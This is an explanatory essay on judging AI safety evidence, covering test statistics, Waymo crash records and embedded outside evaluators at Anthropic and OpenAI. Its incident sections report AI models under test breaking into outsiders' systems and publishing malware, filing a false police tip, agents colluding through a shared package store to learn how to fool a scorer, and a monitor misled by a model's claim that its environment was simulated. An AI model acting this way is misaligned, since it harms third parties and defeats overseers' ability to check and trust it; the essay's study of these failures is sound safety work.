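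The best reply is that people need to know about the process in order to interpret the tests. A student who gets full marks on an exam has shown much less if the teacher handed out the questions beforehand. Suppose one model in ten is unsafe, and 95% of safe models pass a certain test. If 20% of unsafe models also pass, the chance that a model that passes is unsafe is

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 2%.

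But if the developers trained the models on similar questions, so that 90% of unsafe ones learned to pass, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 10%.

In the second case, an outsider learns almost nothing from the model passing the test, although the published score could be identical. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI revised its system card to address a real case of this problem. In one test, researchers gave each model a very hard hacking task and planted a shortcut that involved attacking the test's own equipment. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the equipment 55% of the time, and Astra never did. In the revision, OpenAI said it had not built training exercises to match this test, although it had penalised cheating on other tasks. That makes Astra's result more impressive if readers believe OpenAI's account of the training.

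Knowing about the process can also justify distrust. A report that a company skipped its monitoring is a good reason to worry, even before anyone finds a harmful result. It is much weaker evidence of safety if a report says the company followed every step, because the steps may not have been good enough.

Regulators in other industries rely heavily on process. Drug inspectors examine how a factory makes its pills, because testing every pill would leave none to sell. But the factory makes the same pill millions of times, so its managers can learn which steps prevent defects. AI companies build only a few major models, each different from the last, so they have much less evidence about which steps work.

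A description of a model also needs to cover the instructions and safeguards around it, because its behaviour depends on them. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks designed to elicit mistakes, such as making purchases without permission. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a harmful or unauthorised outcome 18.8% of the time. When OpenAI gave it a policy explaining when to ask the user first, the figure fell to 8.0%. Someone who knew only how OpenAI had trained Sol could not have predicted either figure, and the lower one could be badly wrong for a product without that policy.

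## What tests and incident records can show about a model's safety

The simplest way to check an outcome is to count failures. If a model fails 30 times in 1,000 attempts at a type of task, its failure rate on that type of task is about 3%. Testers looking for dangerous behaviour before a release hope to find none, but a result of zero failures is harder to interpret.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. As with a run of releases without a catastrophe, the chance of *n* attempts without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set that chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

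(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Testers who see no failures in *n* attempts can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Attempts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
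|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 |

The true failure rate may be much lower than the limit, or even zero, but the tests alone can't show that. A thousand clean tests may be plenty if each failure is a minor nuisance, but they are far too few if one failure could kill many people.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, the model stays the same, and the tests resemble real use. AI developers can rarely rely on any of these assumptions.

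Test questions are often variations of one another. If 1,000 tests consist of 50 scenarios that each appear in 20 wordings, and the model treats every wording of a scenario alike, the testers have only 50 independent tests. The limit is then 6% rather than 0.3%.

Developers also replace or update their models every few months, and one version's clean record does not guarantee that the next will behave as well. Even an unchanged model can behave differently in a new setting, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when OpenAI gave it a written policy on when to ask the user first.

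Random testing differs from real use because some users will try to make the model fail. It might hit a particular weakness once in a million attempts, but a person who discovers that weakness can exploit it every time and tell others how. Models may also behave differently in tests that are recognizable as tests.

### Waymo's crash record

Driverless taxis come much closer to meeting these assumptions. Waymo sends its cars down similar streets every day, and a crash is hard to miss. The company also reports its crashes to federal safety authorities (Quartz, 2026).

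Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. It compares the cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, so readers can work out the approximate totals.

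| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 1,025 | about 185 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment | about 435 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or worse | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

Three is a small number, but luck is unlikely to explain the gap. If Waymo's cars averaged nine serious crashes over that distance, which would still be a reduction of about 85%, they would have three or fewer only about 2% of the time.

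Waymo did this analysis itself and has an interest in the result. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American car insurers, did a separate study of about 50 million driverless miles. Driverless car companies report minor scrapes that human drivers would never mention to the police, so a raw comparison would be unfair to the companies. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* explains that the researchers first estimated which crashes a person would probably have had to report. Only 22% of 736 crashes across several companies qualified, including 64 involving Waymo cars operating without a driver. Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), although its rate in Austin was higher than that of human drivers.

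This is good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the city streets they serve, but the cars have had problems on freeways. In November 2026, California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car crashed. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

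Nobody could have predicted this from the average, because Waymo's human benchmarks are for surface streets, and even a large number of ordinary miles are little evidence of how the cars will handle a rare situation. The cars' failures are also not independent, because they share the same software. A fleet can repeat a mistake, such as misreading a road closure, until somebody intervenes, whereas a human driver's mistake is confined to one car.

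Even 270 million miles are too few to assess the risk of the rarest outcomes. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles. If Waymo's cars had driven that distance without being involved in a death, the rule of three would only put their rate below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is hardly better than average.

The risk of a catastrophe from an AI model is much harder to assess. There is no human benchmark against which to compare how often a widely available model helps someone start an epidemic. Before the first such event, every developer has a clean record, so the record can't show whether a developer was careful or lucky. Gelinas made the same argument about ethics boards.

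### Proxies for harm

Developers measure proxies, which are things they can observe before a release and expect to correlate with the harm they care about. For example, they use a model's score on a virology test as a proxy for how much it would help an attacker, and the number of times hired testers get past a safeguard as a proxy for how often criminals will.

A proxy can be measured accurately and still lead to the wrong conclusion about the outcome it stands in for. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because people with more of these beats were more likely to die. The drugs did suppress the beats, but in a randomised trial of two of them (Echt et al., 1991), 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo.

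To validate a test score as a proxy for the harm an AI model causes, researchers would need to record the scores of many models before release and measure the harm from each model afterwards, preferably without knowing its score. They could then see whether the models with worse scores did more harm. They would have to repeat this on models that weren't used to design the test, because a test can be built to fit past results without predicting new ones.

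There are too few models to measure reliably how test scores correlate with incidents. If researchers found a correlation of 0.6 across ten models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about zero to about 0.9. Companies also tend to hold back the models that score worst or add safeguards to them, so researchers may never learn what those models would have done otherwise. Researchers can't yet correlate scores with catastrophes, because none have occurred.

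Validation is more practical for smaller harms. A company could test how readily models ignore restrictions, then check whether the results predict how often its monitors catch them doing so in everyday use. For weapons, researchers can get somewhat closer to the real outcome by giving the model to a random subset of novices and comparing how well those with and without it do at a harmless laboratory task. This is still a proxy, but it measures what people can do with the model rather than what the model can answer.

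### Reliability on easy questions

A model's test score depends a lot on how testers combine its repeated attempts. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam. They grouped the questions into families of four close variants and asked the models each question repeatedly.

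On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Given several chances, they reached 100%. But when Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related questions, they averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, scores for consistency were 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points lower than scores with several chances.

Some of the drop occurs because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of questions. A model that is right 97% of the time, independently on each question, gets four in a row right about 89% of the time and 100 in a row right about 5% of the time. A model with excellent average accuracy on single questions can therefore be unreliable on a long task in which every step has to be right.

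The right way to score a safety test depends on whether it measures a safeguard or a dangerous ability. A safeguard has to work consistently, because one lapse may give an attacker what they need. For a dangerous ability, testers should look at the best of several tries, since an attacker can ask repeatedly and keep the most useful answer. A company that reports only single-try averages could make a safeguard look stronger and a dangerous ability look weaker than they are.

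The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, so these percentages are not failure rates for easy questions in general. Most of the remaining mistakes (73%) were in visual perception, and mistakes such as miscounting coffee mugs do not necessarily make a model dangerous. Still, the exam shows how much one summary score can hide, even for the best models.

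### Tests that models outgrow

A test also stops being informative when models pass nearly all of it. Testers can then say that a model is at least as capable as the hardest task requires, but not how much more capable it is. This makes it harder for a developer to show that a model is still below a danger threshold.

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. In February 2026, METR reported that even its expanded set had few tasks left that were hard enough to test models. In March, METR (2026) warned that the results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, while older models' figures changed less.

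In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used new, harder tasks and found that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year. If that pace continued for another year, testers would need tasks that take a skilled person about seven working weeks, and would have to pay people to do some of them for comparison.

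Those tasks have answers that a computer can check. METR also tried work that depends on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Whether AI can take over AI research depends heavily on this kind of ability, but people have to grade the work, which is slow and leaves more room for disagreement. A developer could easily end up with precise results for the abilities that are easiest to test and only a rough idea of the rest.

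### Models under test that reached real systems

In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases. A week later it published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and in September it published a longer account that added a fourth incident.

All four incidents happened during security exercises from the same outside partner. In each one, the model was told to find a piece of hidden information on a target computer. It was also told that it had no internet access, but the environment had been set up wrongly and it did. The models then broke into outsiders' systems. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it.

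The incidents also illustrate why repeated tests may not be independent. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company in all four separate runs of an exercise.

Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that its models could misbehave this badly. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. There had, however, been a faint hint in its tests of Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained two versions of that model, one with some extra tasks meant to teach it to respect boundaries and one without. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. Anthropic is now reasonably confident that leaving out those tasks was a mistake.

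After the incidents, Anthropic built simulations of similar situations and ran several models through them.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in a security exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the test environment in other coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

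Mythos 5 did far worse than the other models in both simulations, which suggests that the tests measure something real. But Anthropic designed them after seeing how Mythos 5 had misbehaved, so no one has yet shown that they can detect a failure nobody knew about. The two simulations also rank the other models differently. Sonnet 5 looks safer than Opus 5 in the first and less safe in the second, and Mythos 5.1 looks better than Opus 5 only in the second.

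Anthropic warns against taking the percentages literally. An automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raised the rates, and the company doesn't know how often such situations arise in ordinary use. In every security run with a severely harmful action, the model had also written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. A simulation can't easily show what a model would do if it were convinced that everything was real.

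### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes milder cases. Claude models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee, and submitted sensitive forms on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

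In one incident, an automated test had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions", according to Anthropic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

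The police did not know about the false tip Claude had submitted until Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

The impact was minimal mainly because the tip ended up as spam. Nothing Anthropic did in July would have prevented a detective from spending a day on it or a grieving family from hearing about a new witness.

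### Failures that nobody notices

The rule of three has another assumption, which is that somebody notices each failure. If monitoring catches only a share *d* of failures, the chance of detecting one on a given attempt falls from *p* to *pd*, and the highest plausible failure rate after *n* apparently clean attempts rises to

p ≈ 3/(n × d).

If monitors catch every failure, 1,000 attempts with no detected failures put the failure rate below 0.3%. If they catch only one failure in ten, that limit rises to 3%. A company that doesn't know what share of failures its monitors catch (*d*) cannot calculate the limit.

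Anthropic's experience suggests that *d* can be low and hard to guess. Its first search, in July, covered about 141,000 test transcripts but missed a group from tests in which models also had internet access. Staff found that group in August while gathering records for METR's outside investigation. It contained the fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. That is reassuring, especially because the scan also found all four known incidents, but four cases are too few to show what share of unknown ones it would catch.

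Monitors can also miss a clearly visible failure. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitor, which is itself an AI model, accepted this. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Mythos 5 had not tried to hide what it was doing, so a model that did try might be even harder to catch.

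Incident counts are hard to compare between companies, and a rise from one year to the next may only mean that a company started looking for incidents. Before treating a low count as good news, a reader needs to know what the company searched and whether it tested the search by planting known failures.

### When testing causes the harm

The people affected by these incidents were not Anthropic's customers and had not agreed to take part in a test. Testers often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, as they did in the security exercises, so a mistake in the test environment can expose outsiders to a more dangerous version of the model than any customer can use.

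The obvious remedy is to isolate tests from outside systems. Anthropic believes the four security incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. After the October cases, it turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

A model can more easily tell that it is being tested in a simulation when the test uses a sealed imitation of the internet. Anthropic suspects that training in simulations may have made its models too ready to conclude that they are in one. A more realistic test may give better evidence of how the model behaves outside testing, but it can hurt somebody.

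For most purposes, isolation still seems the better choice, because testers can make a simulation more convincing over time but can't undo an attack on a stranger's computer. If a test requires the real internet, they could begin with tasks that involve reading but not sending anything, and use monitors that stop the test at the first sign of trouble. Since January, Anthropic has introduced monitors that halt a test when a model probes the limits of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet.

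### Showing that an assurance is false

Even with so many gaps, outcome evidence is more useful than a well-written policy, because refuting a claim of safety takes much less evidence than establishing one.

Suppose a company says that its model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. By the rule of three, confirming this takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. But if an outsider runs only 1,000 attempts and sees two failures, the claim is very probably false, because a model that met it would fail two or more times in at most about 0.5% of such tests. A test can therefore be far too small to confirm a safety claim and still provide strong evidence against it. This reasoning assumes that the failures are independent and that the outsider didn't choose the attempts because they were likely to go badly.

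Gaps in detection also matter less here. They can make a dangerous model look safe, but they don't cast doubt on the failures that people found.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and said its models had apparently attacked real targets because they took them for part of the simulation. It then reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September, Anthropic withdrew its earlier explanation and concluded that the model had been reckless and had read the evidence in a biased way. It said it should not have relied only on what a model had written to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

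A company can often dismiss a bad test result by arguing that the test was unrealistic, and Anthropic's cautions about its own simulations show that this is sometimes fair. That argument does not apply to the original incidents, which took place on other people's computers.

Most safety frameworks give vague assurances, which are harder to refute than specific ones. A company that has said only that the risk is "low" can still maintain that claim after a failure.

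## Outside evaluators and access to the evidence

AI developers hold most of the evidence about how their models behave before release. The public knows about Anthropic's four security incidents because Anthropic searched its transcripts and published what it found. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing access inside an AI company, can look through such records without waiting for the company to publish them.

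### Why evaluators moved inside

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models, often shortly before release. Apollo Research studies whether models secretly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing finished models is not enough. A model can do serious damage inside the company before its release. The risk also depends on the company's controls, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may notice the test and behave better than usual.

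The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face illustrates the first problem. About 95% of the agents involved (copies of a model working on their own) ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Testing OpenAI's finished products would not have revealed what that model was doing.

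METR had already tried a closer arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. METR reported to the companies privately first and needed their approval to disclose any non-public information. In September, after the break-in, Anthropic promised outside evaluators continuing "employee-like access". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon promised the same.

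### METR's staff at Anthropic

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto, as Boero (2026) emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

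Anthropic gives its reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions, but some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators can see that information and tell the public what they concluded and, as far as possible, why. Two other evaluators, SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

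METR's first assessment under this arrangement came out three weeks later. It was the heavily redacted one on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and it included a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second expert who saw the same material might therefore have reached a different conclusion.

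### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each of the four organisations works within an agreed scope:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists its questions: whether training encourages models to undermine oversight, whether tests can provoke them to do so, whether they do it during internal use, and whether their written reasoning would give them away.
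- METR is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors missed. It can set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has six weeks from early December to review the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, is to help monitor and debug training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings.

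OpenAI can redact confidential information from the assessors' reports and ask them to delay publication. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), don't allow redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo needs records or OpenAI's confirmation before it can tell anyone outside. This rule is defensible because the engineer may be mistaken, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence that a company is least likely to write down. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limited its conclusions.

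Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes another restriction. Transluce will be able to test at least one internal-only model but can't publish any results about such models. Under the same rule, a public report on the Hugging Face break-in would have had to leave out the model responsible for most of the break-in. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so somebody with authority over management will see them.

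| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Selected models, records and staff, depending on the project |
| Staffing | Six people | Six from Apollo, plus teams from the other three |
| Payment | None, but METR accepts free use of models | None for METR or Transluce, though OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs |
| Independence | METR has editorial control, subject to redactions | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI must approve its embedded staff |
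| Right to publish | No veto, but Anthropic can redact | OpenAI can redact and request delays, and Transluce can't report on internal-only models |
| Power to stop a release | None | None |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and points out that the company invited them voluntarily. But he concludes that the terms don't meet Altman's promise, and he thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. Transluce also describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

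In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that the four assessors' scopes are very narrow and that only two of them seem able to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance, and it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Von Arx argues that employees help outsiders find their blind spots, which matters because an evaluator can't request a record it doesn't know exists.

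OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. The last point is only partly right, because although no official standard exists, evaluators had published their conditions two months earlier.

### The open letter's conditions

In September, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, as well as people who run evaluation organisations and would benefit from better terms. They asked for five things:

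1. Evaluators should be independent and keep full editorial control. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them or make payment depend on what they find.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and able to talk to the company's board directly. Companies should redact only for specific reasons, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only for a limited time.
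4. Companies should not be able to retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that will survive such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own senior risk assessors, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes much closer to meeting the fifth condition than OpenAI's pilots do. OpenAI does better on the second condition, because four organisations with different specialities may notice different problems. Anthropic gives its deepest access to METR alone, although it is discussing arrangements with others.

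Accenture is hard to reconcile with the first condition because it has had a large commercial partnership with Anthropic since December 2025. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator would find it awkward to criticise a company that might one day buy it.

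The third condition permits redactions to protect intellectual property, so Anthropic could withhold most of METR's best evidence and still meet it, provided the redactions eventually expired. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend under this condition because it covers all such results, however harmless.

The fourth condition is the hardest for any voluntary programme to meet, because a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite the evaluators back. None of the five conditions would let evaluators stop a release, which is a large part of what separates them from bank examiners.

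### The comparison with bank examiners

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited bank supervision as a precedent when he proposed embedded evaluators. American regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest banks year-round. Like METR's staff at Anthropic, these examiners work among the people they assess and see records that the public cannot.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison with bank examiners because Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. By law, examiners can demand a bank's records, and obstructing them is a crime. Their agencies can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice, fine it or remove its managers. If METR's staff found a dangerous practice at Anthropic, they could complain to the company and, subject to redactions, tell the public.

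METR can tell the public much more than bank examiners can. Examination reports are confidential, and banks aren't allowed to publish their own supervisory ratings. Examiners don't need to persuade the public because they can report to an agency that can act. Embedded evaluators depend on publicity to put pressure on a company, so redactions reduce their influence more than confidentiality reduces a bank examiner's.

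Legal powers help only if regulators use them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it, about three times as many as at similar banks. The Federal Reserve's review concluded that supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix its problems. Working inside a bank can also make examiners too friendly. In 2009, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the finance professor David Beim, found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks. Giving METR the same powers would therefore give it the authority it lacks, but would not keep its evaluators from becoming too friendly with the companies they evaluate.

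### How independent METR is

Gyges also argues that METR is too close to Anthropic and too small. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with a close personal relationship to someone at a client would normally have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly, which seems sensible and fairly cheap.

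METR's funding is a further concern. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Gyges traces that programme's money to Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organisation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the donors expected the money to reach METR, but concedes this is unproven.

METR does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But it accepts access and tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. Gyges points out that tokens are worth money. They aren't much like a fee if METR spends them on the investigation itself, but they give the company leverage because METR could not do the same work without them.

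METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, which is the best reply to the charge that it can't. METR (2026) published both its original and its updated review of Anthropic's February risk report, and recommended that people read the original. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one and had inferred too much from a small survey. METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low based on the evidence in the risk report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests. In November, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic again, this time over whether the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold.

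This shows that METR will publish unwelcome findings, but not that it is as critical as an evaluator with no ties to the company. In a footnote to the Hugging Face investigation, METR acknowledged that its work depends on good relationships with companies. Its investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and this worry affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stood by their substantive conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but the admission also supports part of Gyges's case.

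METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so METR can't watch everything Anthropic does. It doesn't have to if it can choose which records to examine, just as an auditor doesn't check every receipt. But sampling works less well for rare events, because a sample could easily miss one dangerous run among millions.

### Cotra's case for publishing more evidence

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that most of companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to check, although much of this debate assumes that evaluators would be checking them. She focuses on loss of control, the danger that people could no longer correct or stop AI systems. Researchers have no settled way to measure this danger, and a model that does well on alignment tests may only have learned to do well on the tests. Companies also leave some of the important questions out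 of their public claims.

Cotra therefore thinks that producing evidence should come before verification. Evaluators would choose questions that bear on the risk, look for evidence in different ways and publish as much of it as possible. This is meant to spare outsiders from having to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions, though they would still need to trust evaluators not to lie.

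She sees three benefits. The first is that companies would learn from each other. An engineer at one company could read exactly how another monitors its models and test whether the method works. For legal and social reasons, companies can't easily share such details privately, so they rely mainly on public reports, which seldom contain enough detail for others to copy the method.

Second, publication would bring in scientists from outside the industry. They would suffer from a catastrophe as much as anyone, but have less to gain than company employees from moving fast. Cotra expects them to favour standards that give more weight to safety.

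The third benefit is that people could evaluate the evaluators. If an assessor spends a month inside a company and reports only a verdict, nobody can tell whether the investigation was any good. If assessors have to show their evidence and methods, a company gains less from choosing a friendly one. This partly answers Gyges, since outsiders can find errors in a published analysis regardless of who the analyst is friends with.

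Cotra's argument is strongest for broad claims, such as that the risk of losing control is low, and weaker for simple claims about what a company did. For example, OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, and an embedded evaluator could have checked that without any advance in the science.

The first benefit she describes also conflicts with the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions. The details that help a rival make its models safer may also help it build stronger models sooner. This conflict is more serious for some subjects than for others. A study of how quickly AI speeds up research is bound to contain valuable information about the company's research methods, while a study of a break-in may contain much less. METR's two investigations in 2026 fit that pattern.

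### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI invited METR to investigate how the agents had behaved, reasoned and worked together. Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of the research organisation Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free model access. OpenAI let them analyse more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had left for one another, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning.

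OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw to obtain hidden data. Some of the exercises turned out to be impossible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated discovered that they could leave messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents joined this message board, and about 700 of them later took part in the attack.

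METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked and how to fool it, not to steal the answers, as many people had assumed. The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers within hours, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for getting the answers in the wrong way. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not turned on the check the agents were trying to evade.

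METR's report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI's report covers a longer period, including the week when the company did not know what its agents had done, but it contains fewer technical details. It also leaves out the prompt that staff gave the agents. METR at least described the main instructions, under which agents were to use only the intended flaw and would fail if they used another method.

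OpenAI let METR quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. METR's private report had contained more than 100, so METR paraphrased others. OpenAI also redacted some numbers and details of how it had trained and used the research model. It gave other feedback on the draft too, and METR changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions, except where METR noted otherwise.

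| Question | What METR published | What a reader can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the agents attack? | A timeline, message counts, and quoted or paraphrased reasoning | Whether the explanation fits, but not whether the quotations are typical |
| Were the records complete? | How it traced 100 randomly chosen messages to their authors, and what was missing | Whether the estimate is reasonable |
| Why was the research model so persistent? | Little about its training | Almost nothing |
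| Were OpenAI's response and repairs adequate? | Nothing, because OpenAI put this outside the scope | Nothing from this investigation |

Cotra writes that a careful reader's interpretation of the findings can be "about as good as mine". This is fair for the first question but not for the last two. OpenAI chose the dates and the questions, and left out the earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. A reader can conclude that hundreds of agents knowingly worked together on an attack outside their task, and still not know whether OpenAI has fixed the cause.

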